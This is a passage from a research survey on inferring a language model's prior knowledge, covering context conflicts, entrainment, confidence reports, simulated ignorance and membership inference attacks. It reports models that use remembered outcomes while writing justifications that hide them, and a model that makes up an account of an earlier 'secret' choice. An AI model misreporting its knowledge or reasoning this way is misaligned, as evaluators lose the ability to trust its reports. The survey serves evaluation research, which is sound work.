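On real text, the researchers suspect that the test's failure on Pythia is related to how Pythia handles the document marker. They also trained probes for the same task, which did much better:

| Model tested | In-context learning test, AUC | Linear probe on Wikipedia, AUC | Linear probe on other kinds of text, AUC |
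|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.68–0.71 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.79–0.88 |
| Pythia (1B or smaller for the test, 1.4B for the probe) | 0.53–0.54 | 0.87 | 0.67–0.80 |

The probes were trained only on Wikipedia articles, and the other texts were computer code, European Parliament proceedings and questions from online forums. These figures leave out borderline cases. When the researchers included them, the accuracy of one LLaMA probe fell from the high 80s to about 75%. Even so, the model's activations clearly contain more information about what it doesn't know than its reaction to a hint reveals. The in-context test has the advantage of needing only token probabilities, while the probe needs access to activations and labels from a larger model. Both methods predict whether a larger model would be confident, not whether the small one ever saw the fact.

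The test also became less accurate with a stronger model, LLaMA 30B, for which its AUC was only 0.61.

### Conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge

Most of these results come from older models that were not trained as assistants. Newer studies usually state a false fact and record whether the model repeats it, on the assumption that a model is less likely to repeat it when it knows the truth. Whether this holds depends heavily on how the tester introduces the false fact.

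In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five assistant models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The study divided them into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough guide to how often the fact appeared in the models' training data. In one version, the prompt gave a false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before the question. In another, the model answered the question first, and the user then said that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

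| Model | Plain statement: obscure subjects | Plain statement: popular subjects | After its own answer: obscure subjects | After its own answer: popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

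Four of the five models accept a plain statement whether its subject is obscure or famous, so their reaction reveals almost nothing about what they know. A difference between obscure and famous subjects appears once a model has already given its own answer, although part of its resistance may come from seeing that answer. Gemini showed almost no resistance even then.

In a third version, the message containing the false sentence also reminded the model of its earlier answer. For this version, Jeripity Venkata directly compared the models' reactions with their unaided answers. Llama adopted the false answer 83% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 57% when it had been right. GPT-5.5 adopted it 98% of the time in both cases, so a tester could not use its reactions in this design to tell which answers it had known.

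Instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, every model gave the false answer every time when told to use only the document. When told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. Gemini therefore accepted nearly all the false answers in the other versions because it follows documents by default, even though it had the knowledge to do otherwise.

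Training a model as an assistant also changes how it reacts. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families before and after this training. The base versions followed a single false sentence 65–87% of the time, and the assistants only 22–37%. When a fluent passage elaborated the same false claim, the base versions followed it 98–100% of the time and the assistants 88–99%. A tester would therefore conclude that the assistants know far more if the test used only the short sentence, but would find little difference with the long passage.

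Pandere and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. In both versions, largely the same attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) determined whether the model answered from the prompt or from the stored fact. In the models without assistant training, suppressing the five most important heads that carry the prompt's answer reduced how often the models gave that answer by 31 to 83 percentage points. Assistant training had mainly changed how strongly the existing heads affected the answer. This fits a change in how the models treat prompts better than a change in what they know.

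The direction of this change varies between model families. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". After further training, Qwen3 models gave the remembered answer 13 percentage points less often on average. The instruction-trained versions of Ministral 3 gave it 21 points more often, and the reasoning versions 5 points less often. The researchers omitted the usual chat formatting and allowed only ten tokens per answer, so the assistants and reasoning models may behave differently in normal use.

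Larger models generally relied more on memory, as earlier work had suggested. How often a country is mentioned was a less reliable predictor. In 17 of the 31 models, false statements clearly changed answers less for frequently mentioned countries, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and 32B. This may be because models with enough training data store even rare facts firmly. However, the study estimated frequency from general word counts, which may not match Qwen3's training data.

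Minor changes in wording mattered more than any of this. With the question-and-answer format above, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead, it gave the remembered capital 95% of the time. Depending on the wording, the test can therefore suggest that the same model has stored none of the facts or almost all of them.

Fouilhé and colleagues also asked every question without a false statement. The smaller Pythia models and all the GPT-2 models could not name any book's author unaided, so they had no memory that could conflict with the prompt. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more of the capitals right, so when they repeated a false capital, they were usually overriding an answer they could recall. A model can repeat a false statement in the same way whether or not it knows the true answer. Asking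 the question without the statement distinguishes these cases only when the model can recall the fact, so it doesn't help with hidden knowledge.

A model's reaction can depend on the kind of fact as well as its familiarity. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reviews experiments with DynamicQA, a set of questions about fixed, changing and disputed facts. The experiments used a version of the persuasion score that compares the meanings of answers instead of their tokens. False statements moved models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often, and how often a fact changes predicted resistance better than popularity did. A small shift on a changing fact therefore doesn't imply that the model knows it better. Jeripity Venkata tested a related measure, how often people edit the subject's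 entry in the Wikidata database, and found that it added no predictive value beyond popularity. That may be because most of those questions concerned fixed facts, such as who directed a film.

All these studies used false statements written for the experiments. Augenstein and colleagues collected real web pages for fact-checking and found that direct conflicts with a model's knowledge were rare, and that artificial examples exaggerate how often models reject what they read. The rates in these studies may therefore not hold for ordinary documents.

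### Context that carries no evidence

Irrelevant text in the prompt can change a model's answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, when they put the random word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, "Promotion" became a more likely answer. Such words normally have a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the prompt could multiply it by 10 to 100. That is a gain of 2.3 to 4.6 nats in log-probability, more than any model gained in the worked example by learning the answer. The effect appeared in GPT-2 XL and in all four Llama models tested, including one assistant.

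Meaning affects the strength of entrainment. The false statement "Japan is in Africa", placed before a question about Greece, raised the score of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia". A tester who uses a false statement to estimate how much of the reaction to a true one is copying may therefore overestimate it. Unrelated facts can also help by clarifying the question. Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but after a sentence about the main language of Russia it favoured "Spanish". Niu and colleagues count this as useful context, but a tester who saw the probability of "Spanish" jump might wrongly conclude that the model had just learned that Argentines speak Spanish.

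Irrelevant text can also weaken the right answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured the logit of the correct answer, which is the raw score a model computes for a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. Their main example places different texts before "The capital of Germany is":

| Text placed first | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
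| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

In this example, an irrelevant sentence about computers did nearly as much damage as a false claim about the capital. Kukreja and colleagues traced the loss in five open models without assistant training. The models' stored information about the subject, such as Germany, stayed effectively intact, but a small group of attention heads turned partly towards the irrelevant words and passed on less of what supported the right answer. Stopping about ten of these heads from reading the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four reasoning and reading tasks. A fall in the right answer's probability is therefore not a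 sign that the model's grasp of the fact was weak.

Accuracy also falls in more realistic settings. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small model with public training data, on questions alone and on the same questions with an added passage that did not contain the answer. The passage lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on one set of questions and by 1.5 on another. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models also became less accurate, and wrote longer chains of reasoning, as the irrelevant text came to resemble the question more closely.

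A tester can estimate these effects by repeating the test with a statement of similar length that contains no evidence. This statement should use the answer word in an unrelated context to allow for entrainment. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers two suitable measures for whole sentences, the change in the average log-probability that the model will repeat the sentence it has just read and the change for any different reply. Subtracting the change caused by the uninformative statement from the change caused by the real one gives a better estimate of the information's effect.

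The tester has to make this correction separately for each model. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between a statement giving a false capital and the question. This raised the rate at which Pythia 2.8B gave the false capital from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral 3.

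## Confidence and self-report before and after being told

A tester who sees only the model's text output can ask the model how sure it is, tell it the answer, and ask again. Researchers have also trained models to estimate whether they know something. These confidence measures capture different things, and all of them can rise for reasons other than prior knowledge.

### Three measures of confidence

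Token probability is the probability that a model gives to one answer. It can be low even for an answer the model knows, because the model divides its probability among wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Stated confidence is the figure the model writes when asked how sure it is. The model generates this figure as it does any other text, so the figure depends on the wording of the request and on tendencies learned in training.

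The third measure is an estimate the model learns to make from its own record of right and wrong answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called it P(IK), the probability that "I know". They had a model answer each of a large set of trivia questions 30 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone. P(IK) therefore predicts whether the model will answer correctly, without reference to any particular answer.

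On new trivia questions, their largest model's P(IK) separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.86. An estimate trained only on trivia transferred well to arithmetic (0.93) but poorly to school maths problems (0.62) and to predicting the last word of a passage (0.61).

### How the estimate responds to being told

Kadavath and colleagues asked the model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model to make this estimate only on questions without articles. Shorter articles raised P(IK) more, presumably because the answer was easier to find. On maths problems, P(IK) generally rose as the prompt revealed more of a worked solution. Solutions that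 led to a wrong answer partly fooled the model, while solutions to unrelated problems lowered P(IK).

The estimate therefore changes sensibly with new information, but any evidence about what the model already knew is in the 18% estimate from before it read the article.

Even the earlier figure may reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different data. On 650 questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. Each model's average was only five to seven percentage points higher on the questions it alone answered correctly, so most of what P(IK) measured was common to both models.

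Self-reports remain unreliable in later models. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 denied knowing many figures that it could pick correctly from a list. The format of the request also matters. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models probability problems with known answers and asked for several estimates. Also asking the models to weight those estimates increased their average error by 2.75 percentage points. A tester should therefore use the same question and response format before and after telling the model something.

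### What a rise in confidence can mean

Suppose a model's confidence in an answer rises from 40% to 95% after it reads the answer. The model may have seen the answer in training and recognised it. It may instead have checked an answer it had never seen, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Or it may have accepted the answer just because it was in the prompt.

A change in calibration is just as ambiguous. A model will be confident and right whether it has memorised the test, is good at the subject, or has just read the answers. Calibration can also change without any change in knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained as assistants appeared poorly calibrated, but that this was largely corrected by adjusting a single setting that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme.

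### Separating familiar questions from familiar answers

In *LogProber*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) try to separate contamination from competence by measuring how well a model predicts the question. Many models confidently continue the sequence 178178178 correctly, although they have probably never seen that exact question. Predicting the wording of an ordinary question is much harder for a model that hasn't seen it.

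LogProber keeps a running total of the log-probabilities of the question's tokens. If the model recognises the text after a few words, it predicts the rest almost perfectly and the total levels off. This happens with the famous first line of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, but not with a paraphrase of it. LogProber summarises the shape of this curve in a "Safe Score", and a score below 1 suggests contamination.

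Yax and colleagues first tested an early Llama model on seven well-known puzzles, including the one about a bat and a ball that cost £1.10 together. The average score was −0.40, compared with 2.64 for new versions that used different objects. They then trained the model on the new versions, showing it each one 30 times among about 52,000 other examples. When the training included both questions and answers, the average score fell to −0.83, compared with 2.98 for a model trained only on the other examples.

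Yax and colleagues also trained one model to predict only the questions and another to predict only the answers. The second model still read the questions but was not trained to predict their wording. Developers often train assistants this way. The table compares LogProber with CDD, an earlier method that generates many answers to the same question and treats very similar answers as a sign of contamination. Entries with "should" are results they expect but did not measure.

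| What the model learned to predict | Accuracy | LogProber | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Rises | Detects it | Detects it |
| Question only | Does not rise | Detects it | Should miss it |
| Answer only | Rises | Misses it | Should detect it |
| Neither, but the model is good at the task | Already high | No alarm | False alarm |

The false alarms appeared on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Yax and colleagues added 100 of its questions to a Qwen2.5 model's training data, with 100 copies of each. LogProber distinguished these questions from others with more than 98% accuracy. CDD flagged both groups, and did the same in a model that had not received the extra questions. But Qwen2.5 is newer than MMLU, so its developers may already have trained it on some of the answers, in which case CDD was partly right.

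If both LogProber and CDD detect contamination, the model may have learned the question and answer together, or it may have seen the question elsewhere and worked out the answer. If only CDD does, the model may have been trained on the answer or may simply be confident. LogProber therefore helps most with contamination from pretraining, when models learn to predict whole documents. These experiments used many repetitions, and the researchers chose the cutoff of 1 because it worked on their examples. They did not test questions that closely resembled the training text without matching it.

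### Forecasts before and after dated news

Forecasting questions can measure changes in confidence when no answer exists yet. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events. They paired these with news items to make 1,613 question-news pairs, using comments on each question to find when new information might have appeared. Six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each made one forecast as of the question's date and another, with the news in the prompt, as of the news item's date. The researchers compared each shift with the change in the average human forecast over the same period.

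After the models read the news, the change in their stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, matched the direction of the human change (up, down or unchanged) in only 22–35% of cases. Confidence based on token probabilities did no better, at 21–34%. The size of a model's shift typically differed from the human one by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers concluded that the models moved too little. Every model's stated confidence was also further from the human forecast after the model read the news than before.

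Part of the mismatch in direction may come from the scale. The researchers counted any change in the human forecast as a move, however small, but a model's forecast had to move a full point out of ten to count. When they asked the models directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best score rose to 49%. Some news items may also have contained little useful information, since a comment on a question doesn't mean the forecast should change.

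The study matters for inferring prior knowledge mainly because it shows that models can respond weakly to news they have probably never seen. All the questions dated from after October 2023, but the models' exact training cutoffs were unknown, so some models may already have seen some of the news, which would also make their shifts smaller. A tester needs a set of events that the model certainly could not have known about to tell whether a small shift reflects prior knowledge or a weak response to new information.

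### Can a model say what it would have answered before?

People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for it. Each model judged an estimate that other people had made, once without knowing the true value and once after learning it. The average bias was 0.33 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 is the maximum, and the models ranged from 0.12 to 0.53. The lowest score came from a model with one billion parameters that failed to choose an answer in a third of all the study's tests, so it probably doesn't reflect better judgement. Because the models judged other people's estimates, the test can't show whether a model can reconstruct its own earlier answer.

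Jhang's design comes closer to that question. Jhang gives a model a short situation and asks how likely an outcome is. Separate conversations state the outcome and ask what the model would have predicted from the situation alone, with or without an instruction to ignore the outcome. Another version states the outcome and repeats the original question. Asking both questions separates a failed reconstruction from a reasonable update, because learning that an event happened should make a model more confident in it but should not change its estimate of what it would have predicted beforehand. Jhang ran the test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and other models, mainly to see whether asking for several weighted estimates would reduce such biases. Across this and four other kinds of bias, only one of the 45 planned tests found an effect large enough to matter by the study's standard. That effect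 was an increase in error when gpt-oss-120b had to confirm an outcome it had just read.

The clearest evidence on reconstruction comes from *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). Christian and Mazor gave Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also asked the same questions without those details to find out what each model would have answered if it had not known them. The table shows the average absolute difference in log-odds between these blind answers and the answers in each condition.

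| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a version without them, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The models' answers were furthest from their real blind answers when the researchers asked for those blind answers directly. An error of 5.46 is enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into more than 99%. The instructions reduced some average differences between demographic groups, so a model can appear less biased overall while getting worse at reproducing its blind answers.

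Letting the model send the question, without the details, to a fresh copy of itself did work. After seeing the copy's answer, the models usually adopted it, and their answers came closer to the blind ones than with any of the instructions alone. But they rarely used this option unprompted. When asked what they would have decided without the details, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy 35% of the time and Qwen 8% of the time. In a second experiment on personal disputes, both models generally followed a copy that had not been told which side the user was on, but they did so more often when the copy's answer favoured the user.

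To find out what a model would have said before reading a prompt, a tester should ask the question in a new conversation. This doesn't work for information the model learned in training, because a new conversation uses the same weights. The tester then needs a copy of the model saved before that training, which outsiders rarely have.

### Instructions to ignore later knowledge

Researchers who test forecasting often try to avoid this problem by telling a model to use only what people knew on an earlier date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared this simulated ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models about 200 Metaculus questions whose outcomes came before all the models' knowledge cutoffs, and about 275 whose outcomes came after. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and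 the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

Without special instructions, the models did much better on the earlier questions, as expected. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The often-quoted 52% is the share of the gap that remained, not a 52% difference in scores. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

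Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets of questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions about the last three months of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose outcomes neither could have known. This is good evidence that knowledge of the outcomes caused much of the gap.

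The models' written reasoning rarely revealed this knowledge. When they reasoned step by step under the instruction, more than 98% of their explanations did not explicitly mention later events. Yet a gap of 0.097 remained for models trained specifically to reason, and 0.067 for the others. Li and colleagues suggest that the models construct justifications for outcomes they remember. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. This is weak evidence, since a careful forecaster might have said the same. In a clearer case, Gemini 2.5 Flash expressed certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications it was supposed to ignore.

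An earlier study, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), also had mixed results with such instructions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes having the model first restate its cutoff or list relevant facts with their dates. These steps may remove obvious slips, but a model can still use knowledge it never mentions. Naming a past date may even cue the model's knowledge of that period. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) found that adding the date to economic data made all six 2026 models tested more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm ones.

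This failure is useful to a tester. If a model told to ignore later events still forecasts them much better than comparable events it could not have known about, it probably knew many of the outcomes. The test needs a large group of questions, because a model can answer any single one correctly by guessing.

### What "I already knew that" is worth

A model's report about its own past can describe something that never happened. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten options and reply only that it was done. The model's state at that point was the same in every run, but when asked later, it named different options across runs, so it could not have already settled on one. Once a choice was in the conversation, the model kept to it about 99% of the time, so repeating the question would not have revealed that the earlier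 choice was made up.

A model may have learned a fact in training, so its claim "I already knew that" may be true, but a model that has just read the fact for the first time can write the same sentence. Suppose 90% of models that knew the fact would make this claim, and 80% of models that didn't know it would too. By Bayes' rule, the claim should then raise the probability that a model already knew the fact from 50% to only 53%.

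None of these studies measured those two rates. Until someone does, a tester should give the claim almost no weight, because models are so bad at reconstructing their earlier answers. A tester could estimate the second rate by telling the model invented facts and counting how often it claims to have known them.

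## Known and randomised training data: can surprisal identify a single document?

Researchers can use surprisal to look for prior knowledge without relying on a model's self-reports. A document should have lower surprisal under a model that trained on it, and most membership inference on language models is based on this. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied the basic form of this test on classifiers, including some trained on hospital discharge records, where membership itself is private. Language models are harder targets because developers often train them on a document only once. To check whether the test works, researchers need to know what a model trained on, and in the most informative experiments they choose the training documents at random.

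### Five membership scores

Researchers call these tests attacks, whatever the tester's motive. In the formulas below, ℓ(t) is the log-probability the model gives the token at position t, and T is the number of tokens in the text. A higher score is stronger evidence of membership.

The simplest score is the average surprisal with its sign reversed. Its name comes from "loss", the term for average surprisal during training:

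loss score = (1/T) × Σ ℓ(t)

The second score divides by the size of the text after zlib, a common compression program, has shrunk it. Repetitive text is easy to predict but also compresses well, so the division removes some of its advantage:

zlib score = Σ ℓ(t) / compressed length

Min-K% uses only the most surprising tokens, such as unfamiliar names or figures, which an average over the whole text can hide:

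Min-K% = average of the lowest K% of the values ℓ(t)

Min-K%++ first adjusts each token for its position. It subtracts μ(t), the log-probability the model would expect on average at that point, and divides by σ(t), the standard deviation. A token then counts as surprising only if it is improbable compared with what the model expected there:

Min-K%++ = average of the lowest K% of the values (ℓ(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

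The reference ratio compares the model with a second one, the reference model, which ideally differs only in never having seen the text:

reference ratio = (1/T) × Σ [ℓ(t) − ℓ_ref(t)]

An invented example shows why the reference model matters. Suppose the model under test was trained on "Oasis played the Boardwalk" but not on a document containing "Thank you very much". The reference model was trained on neither. It gives "Boardwalk" a probability of 0.05, while the model under test gives it 0.8, and all their other probabilities are the same. The example sets K at 50% rather than the more usual 20% because the texts are short.

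| | "Oasis played the Boardwalk" (member) | "Thank you very much" (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities, model under test | −2.30, −0.69, −0.92, −0.22 | −1.61, −0.11, −0.69, −0.11 |
| Log-probabilities, reference model | −2.30, −0.69, −0.92, −3.00 | −1.61, −0.11, −0.69, −0.11 |
| Loss score | −1.03 | −0.63 |
| Min-50% | −1.61 | −1.15 |
| Reference ratio | 0.69 | 0 |

Only the reference ratio ranks the sentence that the model trained on above the stock phrase. The loss score and Min-K% both rank the phrase higher because it is easier to predict.

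The more elaborate scores often do little better than the simple ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) had a 1.3-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 passages from its training data. They then used membership scores to pick each true continuation from 20 candidates. Most scores did about as well as plain likelihood, and Min-K%++ did worse.

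### Benchmarks that rewarded guessing the date

For several years, published results made membership inference look much easier than it is. Researchers rarely had documents they knew a model had not seen, so many of them used documents written after its training data ended. The best-known benchmark of this kind, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its non-members from pages on events after the start of 2023. A test can separate the two groups by checking for mentions of 2023.

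Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious this problem was by trying to identify members without using a language model. For WikiMIA, their first rule classed a text as a member if every date in it fell before 2023. It caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A simple classifier based only on which words a text contained caught 94.7%. Their methods beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks they examined, five of which appear here.

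| Benchmark | Measure | Best attack using the model | Method using only the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (passages from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
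| Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On the first arXiv benchmark, the researchers looked only at the years of the papers each paper cited. Narrowing the gap to one month removed most but not all of the difference. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used for submissions to a particular conference.

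The word classifiers had an advantage over most attacks because they learned from labelled examples of members and non-members. But the date rule beat the attacks without such training. The attacks may still have detected something about membership, but high scores on these benchmarks are not evidence that they did.

Benchmarks with the same flaw continue to appear, partly because researchers have few alternatives when a model's developer keeps it closed. Yi and Li (2026) built a new version of WikiMIA in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* to test models such as GPT-5, using events from 2015–2016 and from March to September 2025. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) acknowledged the problem in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* and built a harder set, in which members and non-members are earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia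 summaries. This keeps the topic constant, but the later version can still mention later events.

### Thousands of reference models

Poor results on fairer benchmarks could mean that the attacks were too weak or that training leaves too little evidence to find. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which by running one of the strongest known attacks at a scale that normally takes too much compute. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of a collection of web pages, so chance alone decided which pages each model was trained on.

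The attack, called LiRA, uses many reference models for each text, some trained with it and some without. It compares how well the tested model's loss fits each group:

LiRA score = P(loss if the model trained on the text) / P(loss if it did not)

By Bayes' rule, a loss is evidence that a model trained on a page only to the extent that it is more likely for models that did than for models that didn't. Suppose the models that trained on the page give it an average loss of 2.90 and the others 2.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. A loss of 2.90 is 1.65 times as likely for a model that trained on the page as for one that didn't, which would raise a 50% probability of membership to 62%. Because the groups overlap so much, the attack can estimate both accurately and still be unable to decide whether the model trained on the page.

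Hayes and colleagues found this kind of overlap in practice. They used 128 reference models for each attack, after finding that doubling to 256 barely helped. When models saw each page once and the amount of data suited their size, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise steadily with model size, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. For many pages, changing the random order of training could reverse the attack's verdict.

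Repeating the training data made the attack more successful. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. Against another model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes.

Even the most confident verdicts were often wrong. The researchers tested a model with 140 million parameters on a collection in which half the pages were members of the training data. Of the 1,000 pages with the highest scores, 287 were not members. The researchers also tried to make the model reproduce the other 713 by giving it the first 50 tokens of each. For the easiest page, a tester would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the next 50 tokens. As in *Hubble*, surprisal picked up traces of text that the model could barely reproduce.

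The study tested models far smaller than current ones and used only the loss. But it shows that the weak results were not just due to a lack of reference models.

### Matched texts from an open model

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and more realistic family of models, OLMo 2. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, has published the data for every stage of these models' training: pretraining on general text, a shorter period of mid-training on selected material, and post-training, which turns the model into an assistant.

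The researchers collected texts from the same nine kinds of source that the models had trained on, then removed any text in which 20% or more of the 13-token sequences also appeared in the training data. They then searched the training data for texts with similar word frequencies and, where the information was available, similar dates and quality. Like Das and colleagues, they trained a classifier on the words alone to try to tell the two groups apart. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of source, which is about what guessing would achieve.

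Shi and colleagues then ran 15 attacks that need no labelled examples and 3 that do, on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best of the 15 was the zlib score, one of the oldest, with an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 across all 15. The best attack that used labelled examples also scored 0.68, but fell to 0.61 on kinds of text it had not trained on.

Three sets of curated maths problems were a large exception to this average. On them, the better attacks had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Two of the sets came from GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school maths problems, and the zlib score reached 0.99 on one of them with the 32-billion-parameter model. Ordinary web pages about mathematics scored only 0.57, so mathematical content does not explain the difference. One of the maths sets appeared only 1.5 times on average in the training data but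 was easier to detect than web pages that appeared nine times, so repetition does not explain it either. This matters for contamination because benchmark questions are more like these maths problems than like web pages.

Shi and colleagues also made a second version of their benchmark without the matching. The AUC of individual attacks changed by as much as 0.42, in directions that were hard to predict. For web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised perplexity's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the zlib score's by 0.31. A tester therefore can't correct for a poor comparison group by assuming it always raises an attack's AUC.

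Two groups of texts matched on words and dates may still differ in how surprising they were to begin with. If the members happened to be slightly easier to predict, the loss and zlib scores would rank them higher whether or not the model had seen them. Such a difference is unlikely to produce an AUC of 0.99, but it could contribute to the more typical AUCs between 0.5 and 0.7.

### An otherwise identical training run

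Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, removed this uncertainty with an experiment close to the ideal comparison between twins. They repeated the entire 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B. Ai2 had published the starting model and the exact order of the data, so the researchers could train their model on the same text in the same order, except where they swapped in their own documents. Ai2's released model was the twin that had not been trained on those documents.

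Before training, the researchers arranged candidate documents in 7,814 pairs. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and had similar lengths and similar surprisal under the starting model. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data and which was held out. The inserted documents, some repeated, took up about 0.2% of the places in the training sequence.

Most of the results concern 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The inserted document in each of these pairs appeared once, and a search of the earlier training data had found no shared passage of 40 words or more.

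For each document d, the researchers measured the gain, which is the reference ratio with the twin as the reference model:

gain(d) = average log-probability in the new model − average log-probability in the twin

They then subtracted the held-out document's gain from its inserted partner's gain. The average difference was 0.0221 nats per token, equivalent to a perplexity about 2% lower. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs, so a single exposure among billions of tokens has a real effect.

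The effect is still too small to identify most documents. The reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767, but it identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.19% at a 0.1% rate. This is because the difference between partners varied widely, with a standard deviation (0.0309) larger than the average. Many held-out documents gained more than many inserted ones.

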